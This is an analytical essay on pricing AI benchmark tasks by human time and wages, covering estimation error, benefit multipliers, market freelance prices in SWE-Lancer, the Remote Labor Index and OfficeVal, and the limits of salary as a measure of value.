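### What averaging can fix

Asking several people reduces the error if their mistakes are independent. With three estimates per task, the standard deviation of their geometric mean is 1.05 ÷ √3 = 0.61, and the total is too high by a factor of only 1.20.

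The result depends on the type of average. Taking the arithmetic mean of the three estimates would make each task value less erratic, but the benchmark's total would still be 1.74 times the true total on average, because each set of estimates is too high by that factor.

However, estimators often make the same mistakes. For example, three people may all overlook the same difficulty hidden in a task. If shared mistakes account for half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), averaging three estimates only reduces the factor from 1.74 to 1.44. Adding more estimators couldn't bring it below 1.32.

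| Method | Standard deviation of the log error | 80% of results lie within a factor of | Average result relative to typical person's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 1.05 | 3.8 | 1.74 |
| Three estimates, half of the variance shared | 0.86 | 3.0 | 1.44 |
| Three independent estimates | 0.61 | 2.2 | 1.20 |
| One timed attempt | 0.78 | 2.7 | 1.36 |
| Three timed attempts | 0.45 | 1.8 | 1.11 |

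The table assumes geometric means and no bias common to all tasks. Averaging can't reduce such a bias. If every estimator assumes that the worker already knows the project, and this halves the times, the average of a hundred estimates will also be half the correct figure. SWE-bench Verified had three developers judge each task, but all three had the accepted solution in their instructions. Averaging the language models' predictions for WeirdML would reduce the effect of their disagreements, but not of any bias they share. Timing even a few people on a sample of the tasks would do more to reveal that bias than asking more models.

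An error that scales every time estimate by the same factor cancels out in a value-weighted score, but random errors in individual estimates do not. If two tasks deserve equal weight and each has one estimate, half the time one will get at least 2.7 times the weight of the other. With three independent estimates per task, that ratio falls to 1.8.

### Other kinds of work

METR's figures come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They may not apply to the legal, financial and design work in other benchmarks, where the error could be larger or smaller. An accountant who prepares the same type of report every month probably knows how long it takes. A lawyer reviewing the contracts for an unusual company purchase has less experience to base an estimate on, and the time depends on what the documents contain.

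Accuracy also depends on who makes the estimate. METR's researchers estimate how long someone else would need, while the professionals who wrote GDPval's tasks estimated times for work in their own occupations. These professionals have relevant experience, but people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. If professionals in one field underestimate more than those in another, the first field's tasks will get too little weight, and asking more of its members won't correct this.

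## How are hours turned into dollars?

To price an hour, most designers match the task to an occupation, look up the annual pay, divide it by 2,080 working hours and sometimes add something for benefits. Two designers who agree on the hours can still reach prices that differ by a factor of four, because the cost of an hour can mean a typical employee's pay, the employer's full cost or the fee a client pays.

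### Pricing a task in $OneMillion-Bench

$OneMillion-Bench, which Yang and colleagues released in March 2026, is a useful example because it explains each step. Its 400 tasks come from law, finance, industry, healthcare and natural science, and cover 92 specialties such as trademark law, neurosurgery and semiconductors. Half the tasks, called the Global set, are in English. The other half are in Chinese and deal with matters specific to mainland China, such as its cybersecurity law and accounting standards.

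In one legal task, the model plays a judge in Singapore. An American supplier has sued a Singaporean buyer for not paying, and the buyer argues that the contract requires the dispute to be heard in Ohio's courts. Another AI model grades the answer using expert-written criteria that add or subtract points. For example, an answer earns 7 points for correctly explaining when a court should leave a case to a more suitable court, and loses 2 for putting the burden of proof on the wrong side. A model passes a task if it scores at least 70%.

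Two or three senior experts estimate how many hours a task would take. Yang and colleagues then look up the occupation's annual pay in tables from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in industry pay reports or in Chinese wage guidelines. They divide it by 2,080 hours, which is 52 weeks of 40 hours. If the source covers wages only, they multiply by 1.3 to include benefits. For example, an annual wage of $104,000 gives an hourly wage of $50 and a loaded wage of $65, so a 20-hour task has a task value of $1,300.

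The 200 Global tasks have a total value of $1,008,370, or $5,042 each on average. The Chinese tasks have values in yuan.

### Similar hours, very different prices

Tasks in healthcare and natural science take about equally long but have very different values.

| Field | Hours per task | Value per task | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | about 23 | $8,189 | about $356 |
| Natural science | about 22 | $1,907 | about $87 |

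The average healthcare task counts for 4.3 times as much as the average natural science task, and nearly all of the difference comes from hourly pay. If healthcare work were priced at the same hourly rate as scientific work, the average healthcare task would be worth about $1,990 instead of $8,189.

The scientific rate of $87 an hour is consistent with official figures. Without the 1.3 multiplier for benefits, it is $67. That is between the average hourly wages of chemists ($48) and physicists ($82) in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

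The healthcare rate is harder to explain. At 2,080 hours a year, $356 an hour comes to about $740,000, or $570,000 if the rate includes the 1.3 multiplier. Pediatric surgeons, the best-paid occupation in the official tables, average $502,050. Part of the difference may come from the data, because Yang and colleagues also used a report on doctors' pay from the Medical Group Management Association, an industry body, while the official tables exclude self-employed doctors and some bonuses. We can't confirm this from the paper's citations, which oddly list a pay scale for large law firms as a source for finance and medicine.

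The boundary between fields isn't always clear. Molecular biology, for example, is listed as a specialty of both healthcare and natural science. If the wage depends on the field, the same 22-hour molecular biology task could be worth about $7,800 or $1,900, depending on which field the designers assign it to.

### Is 1.3 the right multiplier for benefits?

Yang and colleagues justify the multiplier by noting that benefits make up 31% of total compensation. That percentage is correct. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2025) puts the average cost of an hour's work in June 2025 at $48.05, made up of $33.02 in wages and $15.03 in benefits. But the designers are multiplying wages, so they need benefits as a share of wages, which is 46%:

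48.05 ÷ 33.02 = 1.46

The ratio was the same a year later. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026) gives $49.46 in total and $33.85 in wages for June 2026.

There is a way to arrive at 1.3, though. The bureau counts paid leave as a benefit, but an annual salary already includes pay for vacations and sick days. Counting the $3.61 for paid leave as part of wages gives a ratio close to the one in the benchmark:

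48.05 ÷ (33.02 + 3.61) = 1.31

Multiplying an annual salary by 1.3 therefore gives roughly what the employee costs the employer in a year. To find the cost of an hour's work, the designer then has to divide by the hours actually worked, and 2,080 includes paid leave. Paid leave costs employers about 11% as much as wages, so a person paid for 2,080 hours works about 1,875 of them. The employee on $104,000 costs about $136,000 a year, or $73 per hour worked, which is 1.46 times the $50 hourly wage. Dividing by 2,080 instead gives $65, which leaves out the cost of paid leave.

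The affected task values are therefore about 11% below what an employer pays. This error is small compared with those in the time estimates. If Yang and colleagues had used 1.3 for every Global task, correcting the error would raise the total to about $1.13 million and leave every model's score unchanged. But they use 1.3 only where the source covers wages alone, so those tasks get slightly too little weight compared with tasks priced from sources that already include benefits.

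The multiplier varies by type of worker. In June 2026 it was 1.25 for part-time workers in private companies and 1.63 for state and local government employees. A benchmark that compares a public school teacher's work with a part-time shop assistant's would need a different multiplier for each.

### Nearly 10,000 hours of work

The estimated hours to complete the tasks in $OneMillion-Bench add up to nearly 10,000. Yet Yang and colleagues report that creating all 400 tasks, including the reference answers, took "over 2,000 expert hours". That is a little over five hours to write each question, answer it and prepare the grading points, whereas a healthcare task supposedly takes about 23 hours just to do.

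The two figures may measure different things. An expert who writes a task can choose a problem from past work and already know most of the answer, while someone who receives the same task as a new assignment has to find the relevant rules and data first. The task in the finance example is to explain the yen's movements throughout 2025, with figures on trade, wages and interest rates. An economist who had followed the yen all year could write the explanation much faster than one who hadn't.

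A reference answer can also be shorter than a finished piece of work, because it only has to contain the right points for grading, while a client would expect a polished and checked document. And the 2,000 hours may leave out some of the work, such as the time of some reviewers.

These explanations are all plausible. If the writers were fast because they already knew the answers, 23 hours could still be right for someone starting from scratch. But if the answers are just short, the estimate covers more work than the model has to do. At the benchmark's healthcare rate, five hours of work would cost $1,780 instead of $8,189. Timing a few specialists on tasks they hadn't seen before would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

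### AlphaEval: a model estimates and experts correct

Having several senior experts estimate every task is expensive. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a cheaper method for 94 tasks from seven companies, such as choosing candidates for interview or building a phone app. A language model reads each task, lists the types of professional it would require and estimates the hours for each. The model is instructed to estimate the time a qualified person would need to do the task itself, not the cost of building software to automate it.

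Lu and colleagues match each role to an occupation in the US government's classification and look up its wage. They use the 25th to 75th percentile, which covers the middle half of workers, so each task's value is also a range. They take the 1.3 multiplier from $OneMillion-Bench. They also price the tasks at Beijing wages, with a multiplier of 1.45 for social insurance, housing fund contributions and bonuses.

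People who work in each field then correct the model's hours.

| Work | How experts corrected the hours | Corrected hours as a multiple of the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Set their own hourly rate, which implied fewer hours | 0.33 |
| Software engineering | Reviewed each task, allowing for reused code | 0.38 |
| Hiring | Assumed that reading 20 résumés takes an hour | 0.64 |
| Technology research | Cut every estimate by 20% | 0.80 |
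| Finance | Halved one group of tasks, raised two other tasks by half, left a third group alone | 0.50 to 1.04 |
| Clinical trials | Regrouped ten tasks into three modules | 1.54 |

The model overestimated most of the routine work and underestimated the clinical trials. A single correction for the whole benchmark would therefore have made the clinical estimates worse.

Some of the corrections also change what the price means. The software experts reduced 2,458 hours to 946, partly because a developer could reuse code from one app in the next. The lower price suits a company that orders all 11 apps from the same team, but a company that wanted only one would pay more than the listed value.

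After the corrections, the 94 tasks total 2,420 hours, worth between $154,000 and $231,000. Lu and colleagues put the model's original total at 3,240 hours, which would mean the experts removed a quarter. But their figures for individual fields imply a larger cut. Software engineering started at 2,458 hours and technology research at 298. Finance ended at 803 hours after correction factors of at most 1.04, so it must have started with at least 770. These three fields alone add up to more than 3,500 hours, which exceeds the 3,240 reported for all the tasks.

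The dollar ranges look surprisingly regular. In five of the six fields, the top of the range is 1.5 times the bottom, as it would be if a designer took 20% either side of a midpoint. Real wage ranges vary more between occupations. For lawyers, O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 23-1011.00*, a page on a US government careers site, lists a 25th percentile of $99,760 and a 75th of $215,420, a ratio of 2.2. The dollar ranges also reflect only differences in pay, so an error in the hours could easily put the true cost outside them.

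### One legal task, four prices

Suppose a legal task takes ten hours. Its price depends on whose cost the designer has in mind.

| Basis | Price per hour | Ten-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Median wage of an employed lawyer | $76.76 | $768 |
| The same wage with benefits | $112 | $1,121 |
| Salary of a highly paid lawyer | $169 | $1,690 |
| Fee charged to a client | over $300 | over $3,000 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports the median wage for May 2025. Multiplying it by 1.46 gives the approximate cost to a company that employs its own lawyers.

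The third price is a proxy for the salary at a top law firm. According to Office Blues' *Lawyers*, a page that republishes the bureau's data, one employed lawyer in ten earns at least $351,600 a year, or $169 an hour over 2,080 hours. Lawyers at the best-paying firms may earn more. The bureau's data exclude partners in unincorporated firms and bonuses that don't depend on output, so they leave out some of the highest pay in the profession.

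The client's fee is the least certain of the four because firms negotiate it privately. The figure here comes from Brand and Burnham's remark that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than $600. A fee has to cover the lawyer's pay and the firm's offices, support staff, unbilled time and profit.

Each price suits a different comparison. A company deciding whether its own lawyers should use AI would start from the loaded wage, while one that sends its contracts to an outside firm would start from the fee. The median wage alone is too low for either purpose, but it can still serve as a weight, as it does in GDPval, if benefits add about the same percentage in every occupation.

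Dividing a lawyer's salary by 2,080 can also overstate the hourly wage, because some lawyers work more than 40 hours a week, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If the lawyer earning $351,600 works 50 hours a week, the hourly wage is $135 instead of $169, and the ten-hour task costs $1,350. The same division understates the hourly wage of teachers, who usually work fewer than 2,080 hours a year. For this reason, the bureau publishes only annual pay for most teachers, including those at universities.

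Official tables can also omit the exact figures for high salaries. In the 2024 data on O*NET OnLine, the top figure for lawyers is "$239,200+", meaning at least that much. A designer who ignored the plus sign would value a highly paid lawyer's time at $115 an hour, even if the true rate is higher.

### Mean or median pay

Wage tables usually give both a mean and a median, and a few very high salaries can pull the mean well above the median. These are the bureau's figures for May 2025:

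| Occupation | Median hourly wage | Mean hourly wage | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists | $82.81 | $82.30 | 0.99 |
| Software developers | $65.38 | $71.20 | 1.09 |
| Lawyers | $76.76 | $89.35 | 1.16 |
| Personal financial advisors | $50.51 | $75.32 | 1.49 |

Using mean instead of median wages can change which task has more weight. With median wages, a ten-hour physics task is worth $828 and a ten-hour legal task $768. With mean wages, the physics task is worth $823 and the legal task $894. A ten-hour task for a financial advisor rises the most, from $505 to $753.

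As with completion times, the mean wage is better for pricing a large amount of work spread across many employees, while the median is better for estimating the cost of one typical worker. Neither fits $OneMillion-Bench well if its senior experts estimated the hours for someone as fast as themselves.

The age of the data matters less. The median hourly wage for lawyers rose about 6% between the 2024 and 2025 tables, from $72.67 to $76.76.

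### Which country's wages

Labour costs vary by place even within the United States. In June 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, an hour of work cost employers in its regional data an average of $37.84 in the group of states that includes Alabama and Tennessee, and $55.49 in the Pacific states. Some of that gap reflects different kinds of jobs, so it overstates how much the price of the same task would vary.

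Using another country's wages can change how fields rank by value, as well as the dollar amounts. AlphaEval prices the same hours at both US and Beijing wages. At the midpoint of each range, software engineering is the most valuable field at US wages, with 40% of the total against 32% for finance. At Beijing wages, finance has 43% and software engineering 31%.

This comes from relative pay rather than the exchange rate, since each share compares amounts in the same currency. In the US figures, an hour of software engineering costs $81 and an hour of finance costs $77. In the Chinese figures, an hour of software engineering costs 157 yuan and an hour of finance costs 258. Using Chinese wages would therefore favor AI models that are good at finance over those that are good at programming.

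Some tasks call for an expert from a particular country. One of the Chinese legal tasks in $OneMillion-Bench depends on a guiding case that China's Supreme People's Court issued in 2024, so a client would normally hire a Chinese lawyer for it. But an analyst in either country could write a report on the market for a new product, so the designer has to decide where the buyer would hire.

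## Do prices paid in real markets agree with time multiplied by salary?

Market prices agree only roughly with time multiplied by salary. In the Remote Labor Index, the benchmark with the most useful data on this, longer freelance projects clearly cost more. But multiplying hours by a single wage would give a figure that is off by a factor of more than three for one project in five. A benchmark designer who uses market prices doesn't have to estimate hours or choose a wage, but those prices also depend on who sold the work, where they live and how urgently the client needed it.

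### SWE-Lancer: a million dollars of programming jobs

*Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's collection of over 1,400 software jobs from the freelancing website Upwork. The payouts total $1 million, an average of about $700 per job, and range from $50 for fixing a bug to $32,000 for building a feature.

In some tasks the model writes code, and it passes if the software works in tests that experienced engineers have checked three times. In others it acts as a manager choosing between technical proposals, and it passes if it makes the same choice as the manager originally hired for the job. Because every task has a price, OpenAI could measure how much of the million dollars a model would earn. The leading models in February 2025 failed most of the tasks. That July, OpenAI revised the benchmark so that tasks run without an internet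 connection, because internet access had been the main reason that scores varied between runs.

The $32,000 feature has as much weight as 640 of the $50 fixes. At the median wage of a US software developer, about $65 an hour, $50 pays for 46 minutes of work and $32,000 pays for about 490 hours, or 12 weeks. Models tend to do worse on programming tasks that take people longer, so if those figures are close to the real hours, models should pass many more of the cheap tasks than the expensive ones.

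Market prices apparently didn't agree with time multiplied by salary. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, writes that OpenAI observed no correlation between a task's price and a model's success rate. He would have expected price to be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours, and says he still doesn't know why it didn't correlate with success.

One possible reason is that prices only loosely reflect hours. A client may offer the same standard amount for a bug that takes an hour and one that takes a day. But prices would have to be very noisy to hide the pattern completely. Suppose success has a correlation of −0.5 with hours, and hours have a correlation of 0.785 with prices, as they do on a logarithmic scale in the Remote Labor Index. If price is related to success only through hours, its correlation with success would be −0.5 × 0.785, or about −0.39, which is weaker but still easy to see.

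Prices may also vary less than their range suggests. The average is about $700, so very few tasks can cost close to $32,000, and if most of the others have similar prices, any relationship between price and success would be hard to detect. If OpenAI's comparison included the managerial tasks, they could make it even harder to detect, because a model choosing at random among four proposals would be right a quarter of the time, whether the job cost $50 or $32,000.

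Alternatively, hours may not predict success on this kind of work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as tasks take humans longer. But that benchmark is mostly design and multimedia work, so it is weaker evidence about programming than METR's own tasks are.

### Remote Labor Index: prices and hours from the same people

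For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues collected both a price and a completion time for most projects, so the two can be compared. Of the 240 projects, 207 came from freelancers hired through job posts on Upwork. For most of the others, the researchers found existing work online and asked the people who made it how long it took and what their labour was worth.

Each price is either what the freelancer earned or what the freelancer considered a fair price for redoing the work from scratch, so not every price records a sale. The researchers took the midpoint when someone gave a range, and they didn't adjust for inflation, although most projects with a known date were less than five years old. They have prices for 95% of the projects and hours for 84%.

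The average price of $633 and the average time of 28.9 hours work out to about $22 an hour. That is less than the average US wage of about $33 in June 2025, but more than these freelancers had typically earned on Upwork. The 358 people the researchers recruited had, on average, completed 89 earlier jobs there, worked 2,341 hours and earned $23,364, which comes to 26 hours and $263 per job, or $10 an hour. The benchmark's projects took about as long as the freelancers' usual jobs but paid more than twice as much.

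Freelancers may have submitted their best-paid work as samples, or underestimated how long it took. The "fair prices" could also be higher than clients would have paid. The comparison is approximate because the averages include freelancers whose projects aren't in the benchmark.

The correlation of 0.785 between price and hours sounds high, but it leaves a lot of variation in hourly pay. Mazeika and colleagues describe both distributions as roughly log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of the prices and of the hours follow a bell curve. In such a distribution, the ratio of the mean to the median reveals the standard deviation of the logarithm, which here is about 1.52 for prices and 1.36 for hours. The standard deviation for the hourly rate, which is price divided by hours, is then:

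√(1.52² + 1.36² − 2 × 0.785 × 1.52 × 1.36) = 0.96

About 80% of projects therefore pay within a factor of e^(1.28 × 0.96), or 3.4, of the median hourly rate. That rate is about $17, estimated from the median price of $200 and median time of 11.5 hours, so most projects pay between $5 and $59 an hour.

That is nearly as large as the factor of 3.8 that METR found for errors in time estimates. Using a separate wage for each occupation would remove part of the variation, since an architect normally charges more than someone who transcribes recordings. Another part probably comes from mistakes in the reported hours. But the correlation could overstate the true agreement, because a freelancer asked for a fair price may multiply the hours by a usual rate.

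### Turning prices into scores

The main score in the Remote Labor Index, the automation rate, does not use the prices. It is the share of projects for which a majority of three human evaluators judges the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's and acceptable to a reasonable client.

Dollars earned is the total human price of the projects a model completes, out of a maximum of $143,991. Dividing dollars earned by that maximum gives a value-weighted score.

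Autoflation measures how much cheaper the whole collection becomes if a buyer uses AI wherever it succeeds at a lower cost and people for everything else:

autoflation = 1 − (cost using the cheapest successful option for each project ÷ cost using only people)

Suppose people charge $100, $300 and $600 for three projects, and an AI can complete only the $100 one, at a cost of $5. The automation rate is 33%, and the AI earns $100 of a possible $1,000. Using the AI for that project lowers the total cost of all three from $1,000 to $905, so autoflation is 9.5%.

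Scale AI, which helped develop the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, runs a leaderboard page that describes a different measure called cost savings. This measure averages the percentage saved on each project, so the example would give (95% + 0% + 0%) ÷ 3, or 32%. The same success scores more than three times as high because the $100 project now counts as much as the $600 one.

Autoflation also combines the successes of every model tested so far, using the cheapest success for each project. It can therefore rise when a new model completes a project the others couldn't, but a poor new model can't lower it.

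When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the AI system Manus had the highest automation rate. It completed six projects (2.5%) and earned $1,720, or 1.2% of the total. Grok 4 completed five projects and earned $858, while GPT-5 completed four but earned $1,180. With so few successes, the dollar ranking depends mostly on which projects a model happened to complete.

Manus's six projects were worth $287 each on average, less than half the benchmark's mean of $633. But half of all the projects cost $200 or less, so six projects chosen at random would often average well below the mean. The low average therefore doesn't show that the models could do only cheap work.

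Models have improved quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety reports scores of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 was still first in Scale AI's ranking in July 2026. An early report, The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. Some of the increase comes from the set-up, because the newer models had better supporting software and much more time, up to 24 hours per project.

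A score of 15.8% corresponds to about 38 projects, enough to make a dollar total depend less on luck. But the most expensive project costs $22,500, which is 16% of the benchmark's total dollar value.

The cost of running the AI matters more than it did at launch, when an attempt cost $2.34 on average and autoflation was almost the same as the share of dollars earned. The testers now allow up to $50 per project, and $150 for Fable 5. If a model spends the full $150 on a project priced at the median of $200, the buyer saves only a quarter of the price, before the cost of checking the work. The project would still count as a complete success in both the automation rate and dollars earned.

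### OfficeVal: measured hours, mostly estimated prices

In OmegaUse-OfficeVal, Zhou and colleagues obtained the hours and the prices separately. They hired 20 people with basic office skills, and at least two of them did each of the 100 tasks without help from a language model. A senior expert checked the results and sent back anything inadequate, and the recorded time included corrections. The fastest quarter of workers whose results were acceptable earned 1.5 times the base salary for the day, and the next quarter earned 1.25 times.

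If one person took more than 1.3 times as long as the other, a third person also did the task. The recorded time is the average of the two shortest valid times. For example, if two people take 2 and 4 hours and a third takes 3, the recorded time is 2.5 hours, although the average of all three is 3. This makes the recorded times a little too short on the tasks where people differ most.

A larger problem is that many results that passed the expert's check scored badly in the benchmark's own grading. On 29 of the 100 tasks, even the best human submission scored zero. Work that earned full marks would probably take longer than the recorded average of 2.32 hours.

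When no practitioner had supplied a price, three experts each estimated one from the occupation, the task's complexity and typical pay. The designers averaged the three estimates unless one was an outlier. They discarded the highest estimate if it was at least twice as far from the middle one as the lowest was, and they applied the same rule to the lowest.

Under this rule, a one-yuan change in one expert's estimate can raise the price by 38%. With estimates of 30, 46 and 80 yuan, the gaps between them are 16 and 34, so the designers discard the 80 and set the price at 38 yuan. If the middle estimate were 47, they would keep all three and the price would be 52 yuan.

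The average price is $6.86, or about 47 yuan, for 2.32 hours of work, which implies 20 yuan or $2.95 an hour. At the average US wage, the same work would cost about $77, eleven times as much. The price is low partly because the work is of a kind that the designers say an intern or junior assistant could do, and partly because wages are lower in China. Comparing it with the price of a lawyer's work in a US benchmark therefore makes little sense.

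Zhou and colleagues don't report how closely the hours and prices agree, but their results give some indication. They multiply each task's score by its hours or price and add up the results, so their weighted scores are totals of hours or dollars. Dividing by the benchmark's total of 232 hours or $686 turns them into percentages:

| | Plain score | Weighted by hours | Weighted by price |
|---|---|---|---|
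| Best human submissions | 27.8% | 23.4% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.9% | 13.0% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.5% | 14.9% | 15.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0% | 13.5% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.5% | 11.7% | 11.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.8% | 13.3% | 11.2% |

Both kinds of weighting lower every score, because people and models do worse on the longer and more expensive tasks. For four of the five models, the two weighted scores differ by no more than 0.7 percentage points. The exception, MiniMax M3, ranks third among the models when tasks are weighted by hours and last when they are weighted by price, so it must have done relatively well on tasks that take a long time but pay little.

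Similar totals don't prove that the hours and prices agree task by task, since differences can cancel out. Agreement would also be weak evidence for most of the tasks, because the experts considered typical pay and complexity when they estimated the price, and may have multiplied time by wage to get it. The 20 or so tasks with prices from practitioners would be a better test. Zhou and colleagues have published the hours and price of every task, so others can compare them.

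### Why a price differs from hours times a wage

The same job can have several reasonable prices, partly because a freelancer who charges a fixed price isn't paid more if the work takes longer. Suppose a job usually takes 10 hours but sometimes takes 20. A freelancer who wants $30 an hour might charge $400 to cover that risk, rather than the $300 that comes from multiplying the usual time by the wage. A client with a deadline tomorrow might pay $600 for the same job, and a newcomer who needs a first good review might accept $150.

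Competition can push prices below the typical cost. If three freelancers offer to do a job for $300, $500 and $800 and the client chooses the cheapest, the market price is $300, although the average offer was $533. The cheapest bidder may be unusually fast, live somewhere with low wages or have misjudged the job, and a benchmark designer can't tell which from the price alone.

Freelance websites usually take a fee, so the client pays more than the freelancer receives. If the website keeps 10% of a $200 payment, the client pays $200 and the freelancer receives $180. This difference matters when comparing the cost of AI with the cost of people, but it cancels out in a weighted score if every task has the same percentage fee.

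A salary covers things that a freelance price for a single job may not. Employers pay for meetings, training and quiet days, and in return they have someone available when work arrives. An employee with an hourly wage of $50 might cost $73 per hour with benefits. If that employee spends 70% of their time on the kind of work in the benchmark, each hour of that work costs the employer $73 ÷ 0.7, or about $104. Multiplying the task's hours by the $50 wage captures less than half of that cost.

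Freelancers pay for their own benefits, aren't paid for the time they spend looking for clients, and have less job security. They should therefore charge more per hour than the basic wage of an employee in the same city and occupation. Yet the projects in the Remote Labor Index paid a third less than the average US wage. Lower wages in other countries, competition on the website and the type of work could all contribute to the gap.

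A real payment doesn't depend on a time estimate, which can be wrong by a factor of four, or on the 2,080 hours and the benefits multiplier in $OneMillion-Bench. But it records only one deal. If one client paid $100 for a 20-hour animation by a freelancer in a low-wage country and another paid $600 for an equally long one elsewhere, the second would have six times the weight, whereas a wage table would give both the same weight.

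A designer who has both a project's price and the freelancer's reported hours can use one to check the other. If they imply $300 an hour for routine data entry, or 50 cents an hour for architecture, at least one of them is probably wrong. Asking the freelancer again costs much less than timing someone on the whole job.

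## Does a salary measure what a piece of work is worth?

A salary only partly measures what a piece of work is worth. It is what an employer has to pay for a worker's time, and under fairly strict conditions it equals the value of the last hour the employer buys. The other hours can be worth much more. Market prices have the same limitation, since a client who pays $200 for a job may gain far more than $200 from it.

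### The case for using wages

The standard economic argument is that an employer keeps buying hours as long as each extra hour adds at least as much as it costs. Suppose a shop can hire a bookkeeper at $50 an hour, and each further hour in the week is a little less useful to it:

| Hour | Value to the shop | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $50 |
| 2 | $120 | $50 |
| 3 | $80 | $50 |
| 4 | $50 | $50 |
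| 5 | $30 | $50 |

The shop buys four hours of bookkeeping, and the $50 wage equals the value of the fourth hour. If other shops need bookkeepers too, none can pay much less than $50, because a rival would gain by offering more. In a competitive market, we can therefore use the wage to estimate what an hour of work is worth at the margin, without asking the buyers.

The four hours of bookkeeping are together worth $450 to the shop, more than twice the $200 it pays for them. This difference matters little when adding or cutting one hour, but a lot when AI might take over all the bookkeeping.

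In The New Stack, a technology news site, the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song defended labour cost as a "reasonable proxy" for value, but said it is only one dimension of value. Chow (2026), in *Meta’s new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*, identifies Song as Meta's new vice president for AI research. Labour cost is a practical proxy because official tables give a wage for nearly every occupation, while hardly anyone records what a finished task was worth to its buyer.

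### When pay and value differ

The argument assumes that employers compete for workers, but often they don't compete much. *Monopsony in the US Labor Market* (Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein, 2022) estimates that manufacturing workers receive about 65 cents of each additional dollar they bring in. This distorts a benchmark's scores only if the share varies from job to job. Suppose an hour of nursing and an hour of programming each add $100 of value, but the nurse lives in a town with one hospital and earns $65, while the programmer has many employers to choose from and earns $95. The programming task then gets 46% more weight than an equally valuable nursing task.

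Licensing raises pay by limiting who may do the work. Kleiner and Krueger (2013), in *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market*, found that 29% of US workers needed a government licence and that licensed workers earned about 18% more than similar workers without one. Some of that premium may reflect better training. Law and medicine require licences, so their tasks probably get somewhat too much weight, but 18% is small compared with the error in a time estimate, which can be wrong by a factor of four.

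Unpaid work, such as the open-source software that volunteers write, has value even though its wage is zero. A benchmark designer who prices a volunteer's bug fix at a professional developer's wage is measuring replacement cost, the amount someone would have to pay if the volunteer stopped. In publicly funded work such as public school teaching, pay depends on a government budget and pupils don't pay for lessons, so no sale shows what the lessons are worth. National statistics usually value such services at what they cost to provide, including pay, so comparing a teacher's pay with the official value of teaching is circular.

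Other work benefits people who never pay for it. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, and the rest went mostly to consumers. An employer who captures so little of the benefit has no reason to pay researchers for all of it. The average natural science task in $OneMillion-Bench has less than a quarter of the weight of the average healthcare task, but this doesn't mean the science is worth less to society. Pay can also exceed the benefit to society. A trader who profits by reacting a millisecond sooner may mainly be taking money from a slower trader.

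### One wage for many tasks

Employers pay for a whole job, so weighting benchmark tasks by salary requires estimating a price for each task. In November 2025, Anthropic estimated such prices for the work in 100,000 conversations with Claude. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken a professional, and the researchers multiplied that time by the average wage in the matching occupation. By this estimate, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours and cost $55 in labor. Management tasks averaged $133, legal tasks $119 and food preparation tasks $8.

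This method gives every task in an occupation the same hourly price, so an hour that a lawyer spends formatting a document is worth as much as an hour in court. Suppose a lawyer's week has 30 hours of routine work, which the firm could buy elsewhere for $25 an hour, and 10 hours of difficult work worth $200 an hour:

(30 × $25 + 10 × $200) ÷ 40 = $68.75 an hour

The firm could reasonably pay $68.75 an hour for all 40 hours. But as a weight, that wage is 2.75 times too high for the routine tasks and about a third of what it should be for the difficult ones. Routine tasks may also be easier to specify and grade, so a benchmark may contain more of the tasks that the wage overweights.

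Anthropic gives the example of a programmer who uses Claude to make nine minor documentation edits and one critical software repair. Counting the changes would miss the importance of the repair. Weighting by time helps if the repair takes longer than the edits, but some critical repairs change only one line.

### A contract check that prevents a large loss

Suppose a company is about to sign a contract that has a 5% chance of containing a clause that would cost the company $500,000. An employed lawyer can find the clause in an hour, so the replacement cost of the check is about $112, including benefits. The expected loss without a check is 5% of $500,000, or $25,000, so a reliable check is worth about that much to the company.

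An AI that does the check as well as the lawyer saves the company at most $112 if the lawyer is available, because the lawyer would have prevented the loss anyway. The same check is worth up to $25,000 if the company has to sign tonight and can't reach a lawyer. Multiplying time by salary gives the right answer only when the AI replaces someone.

Weighting by salary also leaves out the cost of a mistake. Suppose the lawyer would catch the clause 98% of the time and the AI 90% of the time. The AI's extra misses would cost the company 8% of $25,000, or $2,000 on average, which is 18 times what it saves on the lawyer. The benchmark still gives the check the same weight as an hour spent reading the terms of a $1,000 order for office supplies, where a miss hardly matters.

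### Slow work and better tools

The formula gives slow work more weight than equally useful quick work. Suppose two companies each want a list of customers who owe them money. One keeps its records in a database, so an employee can produce the list in 6 minutes. The other keeps them on paper, so the job takes 10 hours. The lists are equally useful, but if both employees earn the same wage, the second task gets 100 times the weight of the first.

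When a task is valued by expert time and salary, a better tool lowers its value by shortening the work. If a company's employee takes ten hours to compile a list at $30 an hour, the task is valued at $300. If the company then buys a database that cuts the work to six minutes, the value falls to $3, although the company needs the list as much as before. A task's value therefore depends on the tools that workers had when someone estimated the hours.

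This has an odd result when the new tool is AI. Take a benchmark of two tasks at $50 an hour and a model that passes only task A:

| | Task A | Task B | Model's value-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People work without AI | 10 hours, $500 | 10 hours, $500 | 50% |
| People work with AI | 1 hour, $50 | 10 hours, $500 | 9% |

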